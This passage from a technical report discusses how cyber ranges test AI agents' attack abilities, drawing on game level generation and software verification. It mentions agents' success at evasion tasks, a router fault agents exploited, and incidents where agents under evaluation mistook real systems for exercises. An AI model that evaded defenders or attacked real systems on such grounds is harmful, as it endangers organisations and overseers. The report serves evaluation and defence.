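| No old systems or forgotten accounts | Harder, because there are fewer weak points |
| No real users | Mixed, because there is nobody to deceive and nobody to notice |
| No cloud services | Unclear, because they add both routes and monitoring |

The updates were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. That delay is somewhat longer than the 43-day median in Verizon's data, but the NCSC advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. One benefit of freezing the software is that every model faces the same network.

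AISI acknowledges that a network with no cloud services is unusual today. Adding cloud services could help an attacker by introducing cloud roles with excessive permissions, like those SpecterOps found, but cloud security tools might also detect the attacker.

The most serious gap is that no defenders respond. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a security team time to notice and act. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test doesn't show whether a model could evade a capable team. He added that the newest models could perhaps compromise some British companies on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

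Nearly two years after Ghanem made detection his priority, AISI's hardest range still couldn't test it properly. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on short tasks that test evasion, and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On tasks that involve finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Zero Energy left out evasion, the one skill in which Irregular measured almost no improvement. Irregular's whole set has only 22 tasks, so this is far from conclusive, but it is a good reason to doubt that Astra's lead over Sol would be as large in a defended range.

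### Planted paths

The best argument for planting a path is that designers can test it in advance, which makes an agent's failure easier to interpret. Nobody knew that Zero Energy was solvable until a run succeeded. If AISI had tested only Sol, Sol's failures could have meant that it lacked the skill, that the defences worked or that the range had no solution. The Astra models' successes showed that the range was solvable, but a range designer can't count on having a stronger model available to show this.

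A planted path also gives evaluators a list of steps for partial credit. Without one, they can still record which machines, accounts or forests an agent controls, but they can't easily tell how close it came to its goal. Controlling the corporate forest might put the agent close to the research domain or give it no route there.

Known paths also make it easier to compare agents with people. AISI could estimate that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours because it knew what an attacker had to do. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises both ranges with known completion paths and comparisons with human completion rates, even though the company also helped build Zero Energy.

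The main argument against planting a path is that the designer's choices can reveal it. In the engineering firm's range, the designer put a database password in the settings file on the document server because the attacker needs it for the next step. Most settings files in a real company don't help an attacker. An agent could do well on planted ranges by assuming that anything odd is there for a reason, and then waste time in a real network.

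A planted path also limits what an evaluator can learn about defences. The Last Ones contains weaknesses planted to make sure the attack would work, so a success shows that the agent can find and use them. It doesn't show whether the agent could get through a network whose owners had tried to remove such weaknesses. Zero Energy tests that more directly, despite its flaws.

Designers who don't plant an attack path still influence which attacks are possible, as AISI did by choosing the software, the objective and the starting machine. Planting a path doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it either, because experts who can overlook a router mistake in a network they meant to harden can also overlook a shortcut in a weaker one.

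A planted path is better for ranking models and finding out where they fail. A claim about well-defended organisations needs a range without one, which is informative mainly when an agent succeeds. Evaluators can get some of both benefits by studying the successful runs afterwards. For example, AISI could turn the routes the Astra models took through Zero Energy into milestones for weaker models. This would be useful soon, because Haigh expects openly available models to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027.

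### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective that evaluators can verify. It does not build an organisation or plant vulnerabilities. The model may have to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

Real products already have the details that are hard to generate for a range. A database's components normally have compatible versions because its maker tested them, and thousands of organisations may already use it. But FrontierCyber doesn't test whether an agent can work out how a company's machines, people and documents are related. An agent could do well on it and still fail to search a wiki, as agents did in *AgentCyberRange*.

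GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Apart from the Elite group, the difficulty predictions don't match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular doesn't give the size of each group, so chance may explain some of this. But AISI also misjudged how long Zero Energy would last. Without a known solution, designers have to guess how hard a target is. Knowing the number of steps helps only a little, since models completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, before Cooling Tower, which has seven.

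Astra failed to solve 140 challenges, and these failures are hard to interpret, just as Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been without the Astra runs. Some of the challenges may have no solution that anyone could find in a reasonable time, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

Even real products need some adjustment for use in a range. For one challenge, Irregular turned off a common web browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines harmful web content. Astra took control of a process in that browser, but with normal settings an attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox. The missing Credential Guard is much the same problem, but the consequence is clear here because Irregular states which extra step an attacker would need.

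FrontierCyber also becomes harder to keep current as models solve it. Irregular reports the new vulnerabilities to the products' makers, who will presumably fix them. If Irregular then updates the products, later models will face a different test from Astra's. If it keeps the old versions, scores will stay comparable, but the targets will be outdated and the published fixes may reveal the solutions. Irregular compared Sol and Astra on the same snapshot of the benchmark, so this problem doesn't affect that comparison.

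Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because AISI hardened an entire network but had to leave out one Windows protection and had no responders, whereas Irregular probably means individual products with very strong defences, such as those in its Elite group. "Hardened" means little in a report on a range unless the evaluators list which protections were running.

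### Whether agents know that a range is artificial

In several incidents in 2026, agents under evaluation mistook real systems for part of an exercise, and the NCSC warned that detecting such actions afterwards would not be enough. AISI reported a similar incident in one of its own exercises, in which seven models made 122 runs on two ranges. There is little direct evidence, however, on whether agents recognise a range as artificial.

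An agent attacking Zero Energy has some reason to suspect a test, because no staff are at work and the request is for a single account's password. The suspicion would affect the score only if it changed what the agent did. For example, an agent that assumes every test has a solution might keep trying for 40 hours, when a real intruder would give up and choose another company. An evaluator could measure this effect by telling the agent in half of the runs that the network may have no way in.

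## Procedural generation: what games and machine learning have shown

If strong models use up expert-built ranges as quickly as they did Zero Energy, evaluators will need programs that make new ones. Game developers have written such programs since the 1980s, using procedural generation, which produces content by rules and chance instead of by hand. *Rogue*, an early dungeon game, generated new levels each time a player started. Some games of this type fill a map with solid rock, dig tunnels and rooms outward from an entrance, then scatter monsters and treasure.

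A game level has to meet much the same requirements as a cyber range. The player must be able to finish it, its parts must make sense together, and it must differ from the previous level. A program that digs outward from the entrance will connect every room, but it can still put the key to a locked door behind that door.

### The mission before the map

Dormans's 2010 workshop paper *Adventures in Level Design* distinguishes a game level's mission from its space. The mission is the set of tasks and the order in which they become available, and the space is the rooms and the connections between them. A mission can fit many spaces, and a space can hold several missions. Digging out rooms at random produces only a space, so Dormans generates the mission first and then builds a space to fit it.

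The mission comes from a grammar, a set of rules for replacing one symbol with others. In its simplest form, the grammar has four rules:

```
Dungeon   →  Obstacle, treasure
Obstacle  →  key, Obstacle, lock, Obstacle
Obstacle  →  monster, Obstacle
Obstacle  →  room
```

The program starts with "Dungeon" and applies rules at random until no capitalised symbols remain. One possible result is key, monster, room, lock, monster, room, treasure. Only the second rule creates a lock, and it always puts the key earlier, so the player can always reach a key before needing it. The grammar can also produce a room followed immediately by the treasure. Dormans prevents such short levels by changing the first rule so that every dungeon has at least four obstacles.

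The full version produces a branching graph and marks which items must lie behind which obstacles. A second grammar then adds a piece of the map for each task in turn. It can also join nearby corridors into loops, which might accidentally connect the final room to one near the entrance. To prevent this, the program can close all open connections before or after it adds a particular piece.

In a cyber range, passwords correspond to keys, logins to locks and subnets to rooms. The engineering firm's mission would be the attack chain from the web server to the cost record. The program would then choose a layout. It could put each server in its own subnet, as the firm does, or place the document server among the staff laptops without changing the order of the attack.

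Skandylas and Asplund's range generator also uses locks and keys, but it builds the network first, which limits how long the attack can be. An evaluator who wants 100 ranges that each need five compromises would do better to start with the mission. RangeFactory is closer to this approach because its templates fix the order of the three compromises before the program chooses any software.

Karavolos, Bouwer and Bidarra argue that separating mission from space often leads to generic levels, which could hold many missions but suit none of them especially well. In their method, a designer makes the mission and a grammar turns it into a level. RangeFactory's five templates probably have the same weakness as generic levels, since hundreds of different attack chains fit into them. A network that can hold any attack is unlikely to look like one that a bridge designer or a hospital built for its own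 work.

The larger difference is that a locked door in a game opens only with its key, because the game's program contains no other way to open it. Dormans therefore has to prevent only the shortcuts that his own generator might add, while a range designer also has to find those that came with the software, such as a flaw in a login program.

### Requirements as a program

Dormans' rules describe how to build a level. *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation* (Smith and Mateas, 2011) instead describes the properties a finished level must have and lets a solver find levels that have them. Answer set programming resembles Datalog, the language of facts and rules behind MulVAL, but adds choice rules, which list things that may be true, and integrity constraints, which rule out things that must not be true.

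Two extra lines are enough to let a solver decide where the firm's database password should be, given the firm's other facts and the four attack rules:

```
1 { stores(H, database_password) : server(H) } 1.
:- not run(database).
```

The first line puts the password on exactly one of the three servers. The second rejects any network in which the attacker can't reach the objective. This reduces the number of solutions from three to two, because an attacker who needs the password to enter the database can't get it from the database. The password can be on the document server, as before, or on the web server, where the attacker would find it one pivot earlier.

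Smith and Mateas' main example is a six-by-six maze of coloured tiles, in which the player can move only between tiles of the same colour or of neighbouring colours on a colour wheel. Five lines of code produced mazes, but some were impossible to finish. Adding rules for how the player moves and a requirement that the player can win removed the impossible ones, and another line required solutions of at least 22 steps. The finished program had 49 lines. It made one maze in a quarter of a second and 10,000 in a second, because most of the time for a single maze was spent starting up.

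The solver can also prove that something doesn't exist. It found a six-by-six maze that takes 35 steps and proved that no maze could exceed a certain limit. An earlier generator, which improved mazes by trial and selection, could not have proved this. But the solver did much worse on large mazes. After two hours on a 21-by-21 grid, it had reached only 114 steps, while the earlier generator had produced a maze of 292 steps. Smith and Mateas recommend asking for a level that is good enough, because finding the best possible one is rarely worthwhile. A range designer could likewise ask for an attack of at least five steps instead of the longest possible attack.

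Designers seldom know all their requirements in advance, so Smith and Mateas generate a few levels, look for something wrong and add a constraint that excludes it. In their project to generate rules for small arcade games, the solver produced a game in which the player had to escape but was completely walled in. A constraint can exclude all such games. It is also easier to list ways in which a maze is too easy than to define difficulty. A similar constraint for cyber ranges might be that no password opens more than two machines on the attack chain.

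This is the method most clearly tried in cyber ranges, since ALPACA searches for attack paths with a logic program and VSDL gives a network's requirements to a solver. DIORAMA, a map generator for a strategy game, uses a solver to place cliffs, bases and oil wells together. Ordinary programs then smooth the terrain and draw roads, which can't break the game. In a range, however, any background host added afterwards may open a shortcut for the attacker, so the designer has to run the solver again on the finished network.

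A solver also needs a description of the properties it must satisfy, and some properties are impractical to describe. Smith and Mateas give the example of the result of running an arbitrary program. They suggest putting the solver inside a larger process that generates a candidate, tests it by other means and discards the failures. RangeFactory has this structure. It generates candidates under compatibility rules and tests them with a real attack. A maze that satisfies its constraints needs no such test, because the constraints cover everything that can happen in the maze.

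### Agreement between neighbours

WaveFunctionCollapse, which the game developer Maxim Gumin released in 2016, needs no written requirements and can learn its rules from one small picture. Karth and Smith (2017), in *WaveFunctionCollapse is Constraint Solving in the Wild*, explain how it works:

1. The program cuts the example into small overlapping squares and records which squares fit beside which.
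2. It starts a larger picture in which every position could still hold any square.
3. It goes to the position with the least uncertainty and picks one of the remaining squares at random, favouring those that are common in the example.
4. It removes every square that no longer fits from the neighbouring positions, then from their neighbours, until nothing changes.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the picture is complete. If some position has no possible square left, it starts again from nothing.

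Every small patch of the result therefore also occurs in the example. Karth and Smith gave the same task to a general solver, which made 48-by-48 pictures from three of Gumin's examples. Each picture has 2,304 positions, but the solver made only about 325 to 433 choices on average, never undoing one, and the removals in step 4 settled everything else.

Karth and Smith then required every square in the example to appear somewhere in the generated picture. This made little difference with two of the examples, but with the third, the solver ran into hundreds of dead ends. It recovered quickly when it could undo recent choices, but when it had to start again after each dead end, as Gumin's program does, it found no solution within a minute.

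Whether a player can finish a level also depends on the whole map, and *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (2025) lists this among the algorithm's weaknesses. To fix this, the game *Caves of Qud* adds doorways and connections after the algorithm has run. According to *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026), Lee, Partlan and Cooper instead worked out the player's possible paths in advance in 2020 and built neighbour rules that guarantee the player can reach the end.

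For a range, the squares would be machines and the neighbour rules would define which services can connect to each other. An organisation could supply a small part of its network as the example. The algorithm would need changes because machines don't sit on a grid. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) mentions versions that work on graphs and others that add global constraints.

Neighbour rules would work for facts that all machines share, but not for facts that depend on a count or a route. If every machine must have the same company name as each machine it connects to, and the whole network is connected, then the name is the same everywhere. The same is true of the directory name and the username format. But no rule about pairs of machines can ensure that the firm has exactly 40 employees, that one of them is the administrator, or that an attacker can get from the portal to the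 cost record.

The range generators C-CyberBattleSim and RangeFactory already use some compatibility rules, but neither learns from an example network which machines belong together. Such learning would also be less reliable than it is with pictures, where two squares either fit or they don't. In a network, a portal and a database may work together only while a third machine, such as the directory server, is running.

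### A past for the engineering firm

Tarn and Zach Adams's game *Dwarf Fortress* generates a whole world before the player arrives. In *The Making Of Dwarf Fortress* (Harris, 2008), Tarn Adams says that people who write world generators often begin by placing forests, deserts and rivers, then find a desert beside a swamp and have trouble fixing it. His program generates the causes of terrain first. It makes an elevation map, adds layers such as temperature, rainfall and drainage, and only then classifies the land, as he describes in *Simulation Principles from Dwarf Fortress*. An area becomes a swamp if its rainfall is at least 66 out of 100 and its drainage is below 50. Neighbouring areas usually make sense together because the same rainfall and slopes produced both. The program then adds rivers, plants and animals, which form the setting for a simulated history.

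A company's network also results from past events, such as hiring people and replacing machines. The history below is an invented example for the engineering firm. A program would generate the events in the middle column, then derive the traces in the right column from them.

| Date | Event | What remains in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2013 | Six engineers found the firm and buy a server, which they call Forth | Project folders dating back to 2013, and six accounts that use first names, such as "moira" |
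| 12 September 2016 | The firm, now 22 people, hires its first administrator | New accounts use an initial and a surname, while the founders keep their old ones |
| 20 May 2019 | A supplier installs the document server, and the administrator copies the drawings to it | A maintenance account with its factory password, and old drawings that list the administrator as their owner |
| 9 October 2021 | The administrator moves the cost records from Forth to a new database server and retires Forth | The database password in a settings file on the document server, and a backup job and a firewall rule that still name Forth |
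| 14 March 2025 | Daniel Reyes, an engineer, leaves | His page on the website, his open account "dreyes", and no files that he changed after that day |
| 3 February 2026 | The portal's maker releases a security update, and the office staff don't install it | A portal with a publicly known flaw |

All three weaknesses in the firm's attack chain now have a cause, and so do the contradictions. For example, the database password is in the settings file because the cost forms stopped working when the records moved, and the administrator needed them running again by Monday. An agent looking for Forth could learn from the date of the last successful backup that the search isn't worth continuing.

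The generator needs rules for types of event, and each rule can produce many traces. The rule for a departure might be:

```
leave(person, date):
    the person changes no files after date
    close the account          unless forgotten
    remove the website page    unless forgotten
```

The designer sets how often people forget to delete records. Suppose five records name Forth and the administrator deletes each one independently with a probability of 80%. On average one record survives, but about a third of the generated firms (0.8⁵, or 33%) have no trace of Forth. Instead of guessing the probability, the designer could base it on measurements, such as Verizon's on how long configuration mistakes last.

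Generating weaknesses from a shared past can also reproduce how they tend to occur together. If the program gives some firms an overworked administrator, those firms will have more old accounts and saved passwords, and will install updates later.

A believable history won't necessarily produce an attack path. If each of the firm's three weaknesses appeared independently in 30% of histories, all three would appear together in 2.7%, about one history in 37. Checking for a path with a formal model takes seconds, so the designer could generate several hundred histories and keep those that have one. This favours badly run firms, so the networks kept would be less secure on average than all those generated. A designer who needs a particular attack could instead fix the events that make it possible and generate the rest of the history.

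Among the range tools, LudusHound is closest to this method because the directory it copies has a real history. SecGen and ADSynth don't derive their output from a sequence of past events, and it is unclear whether any range generator does.

Simulating a past is difficult even in a game. In Paprika!'s *Interview With Tarn Adams*, Adams describes having to track populations over hundreds of years and says the problem isn't fully solved in the game. A range has a further difficulty, because real software records when events happen. A program can set the date on a drawing, but Active Directory stamps each account with its creation time. If the generator creates all 40 accounts on the morning of the test, the directory will show 40 people joining the firm within a minute. To avoid this, the generator could set the machines' clocks back to 2013 and carry out the events in order, if the software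 and its licences still work with the wrong date.

### What a generator never makes

A generator can produce millions of levels that are nearly the same. *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, another workshop paper from 2010, by Smith and Whitehead, proposes a way to see this by generating many levels, plotting them on measures that describe the finished level, and repeating the plot with different generator settings. Crowded areas show what the generator usually makes, and empty areas show what it rarely or never makes. The measures shouldn't be settings of the generator, because the plot would then only show what the designer asked for.

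Launchpad's developers tested how it generates levels for games in which the player runs and jumps between platforms. They measured each level's linearity, meaning how closely its platforms follow a straight line, and its leniency, meaning how few ways the player can come to harm. A plot of 10,000 levels on these two measures showed a clear but unintended bias towards straight levels.

Smith and Whitehead traced the bias to a late change in the program. They had made each component slightly more likely to reappear after its first use, to give levels recognisable patterns. Upward jumps then tended to follow upward jumps, and the platforms formed a line. They write that they would never have noticed this without the plot.

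*Graph-based Generation of Action-Adventure Dungeon Levels using Answer Set Programming* (Smith, Padget and Vidler, 2018) applied the same analysis to dungeons that a solver generated as graphs, which are closer to computer networks than platforms are. For a range, useful measures might be the number of compromises on the shortest attack path and the number of links a defender would have to cut to stop every attack. Every planted path in RangeBench has three compromises, so its 1,148 ranges would form a single line on a plot of these two measures if none had shortcuts. Any range below that line would contain an attack path shorter than the planted one.

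Range designers more often report totals, such as Skandylas and Asplund's 11.5 million networks. A plot of attack length against the number of distinct vulnerabilities might show that those networks cluster in a small area. The measures have to suit the purpose, and linearity, for example, would not be informative about a network. An empty area of the plot isn't necessarily a fault, since real companies' networks may not fall there either. An evaluator can check by plotting any available real networks on the same axes. The university directory that Nguyen and colleagues used would provide one point.

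### Practice levels and test levels

Machine-learning researchers took up procedural generation because agents trained on a few fixed levels may memorise them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), from OpenAI, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games for which a program can generate an almost unlimited number of levels. The levels vary in layout, artwork, and the positions and timing of objects, so an agent has to learn behaviour that works across them.

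*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual Procgen experiment. An agent practises on the first 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps. Researchers then test it on the full range of levels and average its score over 100 attempts. The gap between this score and its score on the practice levels shows how much of its skill depends on levels it has already seen. Procgen was also the basis of a public competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) calls the competition the first, to its organisers' knowledge, to focus directly on generalisation across many generated tasks.

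The 200 levels are a convention, and there is no reason to expect 200 to be enough for cyber ranges. RangeBench has more than 200 attack chains, but they are built from a few templates and reuse many of the same vulnerable environments. A Procgen level also takes almost no time to run, while a single RangeBench attempt can take an hour.

The experiment's design is easier to transfer than its numbers. Jiang and colleagues have collected runs on their ranges as possible training data, so a developer could train a model on some ranges and test it on others. Splitting the ranges at random would give a misleading result, because each chain appears in four networks. If a developer trained on a random 80% of the ranges, about 99% of the test ranges would have the same chain as at least one training range (1 − 0.2³), and the model could score well by memorizing the attack.

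Keeping all four copies together would solve that problem, but the same vulnerable software would still appear in both training and testing. A stricter test would keep one whole template and a set of environments out of training. A developer could make several such splits and compare the results. The model would have learned particular attacks if its score fell mainly when the software was new, or the layouts if it fell mainly when the template was new.

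A Procgen level generated from a new random seed is new to every agent, but a language model may already have memorized the attacks that work on a new network built from public vulnerabilities.

### Ranges that change with the agent

Some games adjust a level while the player is in it. Dormans suggests generating the mission in advance, so that the level keeps its structure, and letting the space grow as the player moves. The program could then add fewer monsters after many fights, or more if the player seems to seek them out. A simpler version leaves a few rooms undecided until the player opens the door. Dormans and Bakkes (2011) developed the approach further in *Generating Missions and Spaces for Adaptable Play Experiences*.

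Cyber ranges have begun to adapt by including defenders, as *AgentCyberRange* and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* do. These defenders react as an organisation might, but they don't adjust the difficulty to keep the attacker learning, the way a training environment would.

Leaving part of a range undecided is harder than leaving a room in a game undecided. A game tracks exactly what the player has seen, but an agent may have scanned a machine an hour before attacking it. If the machine's software changes in between, the agent has evidence of a contradiction that no real company would produce. Deploying new machines can also take minutes, so an adaptive range would have to keep alternatives ready.

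Adaptation also makes scores harder to compare, because two agents no longer face the same test. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing between finished ranges instead of altering one during a run. On RangeBench, for example, an agent that succeeds with seven machines and full instructions could next face 50 machines or be given only the entry address. Computerized school exams often work this way, but they rely on knowing in advance how difficult each question is. To know this for a range, an evaluator would first have to run several agents on it.

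## Consistency checks: what software testing and network verification offer

A program that generates the engineering firm's history, accounts and documents would have bugs. Running an attack from start to finish would reveal only the bugs that block it. Network engineers, programmers and database designers have long had to find errors in systems too large to read through, and their methods work on a range with little change.

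### Which packets can travel where

Data crosses a network in packets, each labelled with a source and destination address. Routers and firewalls handle packets according to their configuration files. An error may come from how two files interact, so an engineer can read both and still miss it. Searching the text for suspicious patterns is also unreliable because it can miss many bugs and raise false alarms, as Beckett notes in *Simplifying Network Configuration*.

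Fogel, Fung and colleagues, in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, presented Batfish, a tool that works out the combined effect of the files before anyone loads them:

1. It translates files for different makes of router into one common description.
2. It computes where each router would send each packet, given which links are working and which routes the neighbouring networks announce.
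3. It looks for a packet that would break a rule, such as that nothing from one machine may reach another.
4. If it finds one, it traces the packet's path and lists the configuration entries responsible.

Batfish found 191 violations of three general rules in two working university networks that had no errors the operators knew of. One of the rules is that a packet shouldn't arrive by one route and disappear on another. The operators confirmed 119 violations as undesirable and fixed 33. Most of the rest were deliberate, such as a department with a single link because it couldn't afford a second, but some came from a wrong assumption in Batfish.

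The original version of Batfish took about four hours to compute the routes for the larger network. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the current version can analyse 2,735 devices and answer 100 questions about them in five minutes on a laptop. Batfish's developers dropped Datalog, the language behind MulVAL, because it was slow and couldn't easily express everything routers do.

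Batfish now handles packets in sets, each described by a logical formula over the bits of a packet's header. It starts with all the packets that could enter at one point, follows every connection, removes the packets each rule blocks, and continues until the sets stop changing.

Batfish checks a network under one set of outside conditions at a time. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presented Minesweeper, which turns the configuration files into a single formula that covers every possible route announcement from outside. Minesweeper was used to check four rules in 152 networks of a large cloud provider and found 120 violations. An isolated range needs this less, because no outside network announces routes to it.

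### Asking about a false address

A fault in Zero Energy's router let agents pass off their own connections as internal ones. A designer could check the engineering firm for the same fault by asking Batfish a question like this:

```
enters at:       the router's connection to the attacker's machine
source address:  any address inside the firm
destination:     the document server or the database
expected:        no such packet arrives
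```

Batfish starts with every packet that fits the first three lines. If the router drops packets that arrive from outside with an inside address, no packets are left after that rule and the firm passes. The firewall lets the web server connect to the document server, and it recognises the web server only by its address. If the designer forgot the router's rule, packets that falsely carry that address would get through, and Batfish would show an example.

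Trying these packets one by one, as ScenarioForge does with ordinary connections, would take too long. The 256 possible source addresses and 65,536 source ports give nearly 17 million combinations for a single service.

Batfish leaves unlikely addresses out of some queries unless the user asks for them, because engineers who ask whether one machine can reach another usually don't care about false addresses. An attack normally needs replies too, which might go to the real web server instead of the attacker. Brown and colleagues describe a separate analysis for packets that can make the round trip. A query in the other direction, from the web server to the attacker, would show whether the firewall permits the return connection that the attack on the portal may need.

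AISI describes Zero Energy's fault as a misconfiguration, so Batfish could probably have found it if Batfish supports that router's software. But Batfish assumes that routers behave as its model predicts. Brown and colleagues found that most errors in the model came from undocumented behaviour, such as how a router handles a configuration file that refers to an undefined list. They now build small networks with real router software and compare them with the model every day. A range designer should likewise repeat the most important checks on the deployed router.

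Batfish appeals to a range designer mainly because it needs no running network. Engineers already use it to check new designs before they build a test version. One engineer planned to change two devices but found, after several rounds of checks with Batfish, that ten needed changing.

### Rules tested on many generated firms

QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 for the programming language Haskell, tests a program against a rule instead of a list of examples, an approach called property-based testing. A programmer might state that sorting a list never changes its length. QuickCheck then generates random lists, runs the program on each one and reports any list that breaks the rule. Later versions also shrink the failing list by removing items for as long as the failure persists, because a failure with three items is easier to understand than one with 300.

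For a range generator, the rule might be that no two employees share an account. Suppose a generated firm of 40 people breaks it. The test program removes some of the staff, checks the rule again, and keeps the smaller firm if it still breaks the rule. It repeats this until only Daniel Reyes and Diana Reyes are left, both with the username "dreyes". It is then easy to see that the generator builds usernames from an initial and a surname without checking whether the username is already taken.

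If a fault occurs in one firm out of 100, testing 300 firms gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tests take little time when the program can check the rule on a written description. Deploying all 300 firms, at RangeFactory's average of 16.2 minutes each, would take one worker more than three days, so rules about running software are better tested on a small sample.

### Programs that are valid by construction

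Random generation is less useful when most of the results are meaningless. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had to solve this problem to test compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their generator, Csmith, writes random C programs. Several compilers translate each program, and the compiled versions should all print the same number. If one prints something different, its compiler is probably wrong.

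Comparing compilers' outputs reveals bugs only if the test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that it leaves undefined, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. If compilers disagree on such a program, that doesn't show that any of them has a bug, just as an agent's failure on an unsolvable range doesn't show that the agent lacks skill.

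Csmith avoids undefined behaviour by keeping a record of the context as it writes. The record includes which variables exist, which ones the current statement has read or changed, and what each pointer can lead to. (A pointer is a variable that holds the location of another.) Csmith adds each piece of code in four steps:

1. It picks a kind of statement at random and tries again if the context doesn't allow it.
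2. It picks the variables and functions that the statement needs, or creates new ones.
3. It updates the record.
4. It checks the new piece for unsafe operations. If it finds one, it deletes the piece and restores the old record.

A range generator could write a handover note in the same way. The note has to name an administrator, so the generator picks an employee who had that job on the note's date, or adds one to the firm along with an account. If the note contradicts an existing fact about the firm, the generator discards it and writes another.

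A later addition can also make earlier code unsafe. In a loop, for example, the last line might clear a pointer that the first line needs on the next pass. Csmith rechecks the program when it completes a loop and deletes code from the end of the loop until the remaining code is safe. Yang and colleagues found this about three times as fast as running the full check before every addition.

The firm's history could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the generator adds a 2024 event in which the administrator changes the database password and updates the cost forms but forgets the old settings file. The password in that file no longer works, so the attack chain breaks, though it was sound when the generator created it. The generator would have to recheck the chain after adding the event.

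In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Csmith stopped finding mistranslations in only one compiler, a development version of CompCert, much of which its developers had mathematically proved correct. Earlier versions had errors in the parts that the proof didn't cover. In one case, the formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. A formal attack model can similarly omit a return connection.

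Csmith has bugs too. Regehr, one of its developers, wrote that its roughly 40,000 lines probably contain about as many bugs per line as an average compiler. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that some development versions produced programs that compiled and ran without trouble despite having undefined behaviour, a problem exposed by Frama-C, a separate tool for analysing C code. A range generator needs independent checks for the same reason, preferably from somebody who didn't write it.

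### References to things that exist

Databases can prevent one type of contradiction automatically. In the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, one record can refer to another by a key, such as an employee number. Referential integrity requires that the other record exist. If someone at the 40-person firm enters hours for employee number 41, the database rejects the entry. It can also block the deletion of an employee's record while that employee still has hours on record.

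Nothing normally enforces this rule between machines. One of the university networks that Fogel and colleagues examined had a serious error of this kind, a broken reference. Somebody had mistyped the name of a list that limited which routes a department could announce. Because no list had the mistyped name, the router accepted every route, and the department could have diverted traffic meant for other departments. Batfish now checks directly for undefined names, which is easier than finding such a mistake by tracing its effects through the network.

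For a range, a program could collect every name in the files, settings and firewall rules, then look up each one:

```
broken(F, N)  if  mentions(F, N)  and  not exists(N)
```

This rule would reject the fourth server that never existed. It would also reject the backup job that still names Forth, the server the firm retired in 2021, although real companies have many such leftovers. Adding a date separates the two:

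```
broken(F, N)  if  wrote(F, N, D)  and  not existed(N, D)
```

Here, *D* is the date someone wrote the name *N* in file *F*. The backup job passes the check because Forth existed when the administrator set up the job. A reference to the invented server fails on any date.

### Eight checks for the firm

The table applies these methods to the engineering firm. Each check can pass a network that has a closely related fault.

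| Rule | Data it reads | Fault it finds | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No packet from the attacker's machine reaches an internal server, whatever source address it has | Router and firewall configurations | The router accepts inside addresses from outside | A bug makes the router ignore its configuration |
| The firewall permits every connection the attack needs | Firewall configuration and recorded runtime conditions | The firewall blocks the return connection from the portal | The attack needs a connection that nobody recorded |
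| Every name in a file belonged to something that existed when somebody wrote it | Files, accounts, machine list and history | A backup file names a server that never existed | A handover note names a real engineer as the administrator |
| Staff can open what they use every day | Permissions, groups and job roles | The group for the cost forms is empty | The group includes the whole firm |
| Nothing happens before its cause | File dates, staff records and software release dates | The web server has an update from before its release | All 40 accounts date from the same minute |
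| Every program can run on its machine | Software lists and operating systems | A Linux server starts a Windows program | The program runs, but nobody at the firm would need it |
| Each engineer has saved drawings on many different days | File owners and dates | One account created every file | The dates are believable, but the drawings are blank |
| Documents suit the firm's business | The text of the documents | Project folders contain hospital letters | A bridge calculation has impossible numbers |

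Checking the rules about packets and connections requires a tool like Batfish. A simple program can check most of the others, but a person or a language model has to judge whether documents suit the business.

Checks can also distort the design. Brown and colleagues noticed engineers changing their networks to make them easier for Batfish to analyse. A range designer might similarly leave out an unsupported router or a folder of messy notes, which would help the range pass its checks but make it look less like a real company.

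### Inserting faults on purpose

If all eight checks pass, the firm may be consistent or the checks may not work. An evaluator can test the checks by deliberately damaging copies of the firm. Programmers do something similar, called mutation testing. They make one small change to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and see whether any test fails.

Counting how much of the firm the checks read would be easier but less informative. When Yang and colleagues added random programs generated by Csmith to two compilers' existing tests, the share of the compilers' code being run barely rose, even though Csmith had found bugs that the existing tests missed.

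Suppose an evaluator makes 20 copies of the firm and puts one fault into each, and the checks find 16 of the 20 faults. The detection rate is 80%, although with so few copies the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Suppose the checks also find eight faults in the original firm. If those were as easy to find as the inserted ones, the original had about ten faults (8 ÷ 0.8), so about two remain undetected. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, between one and six could remain.

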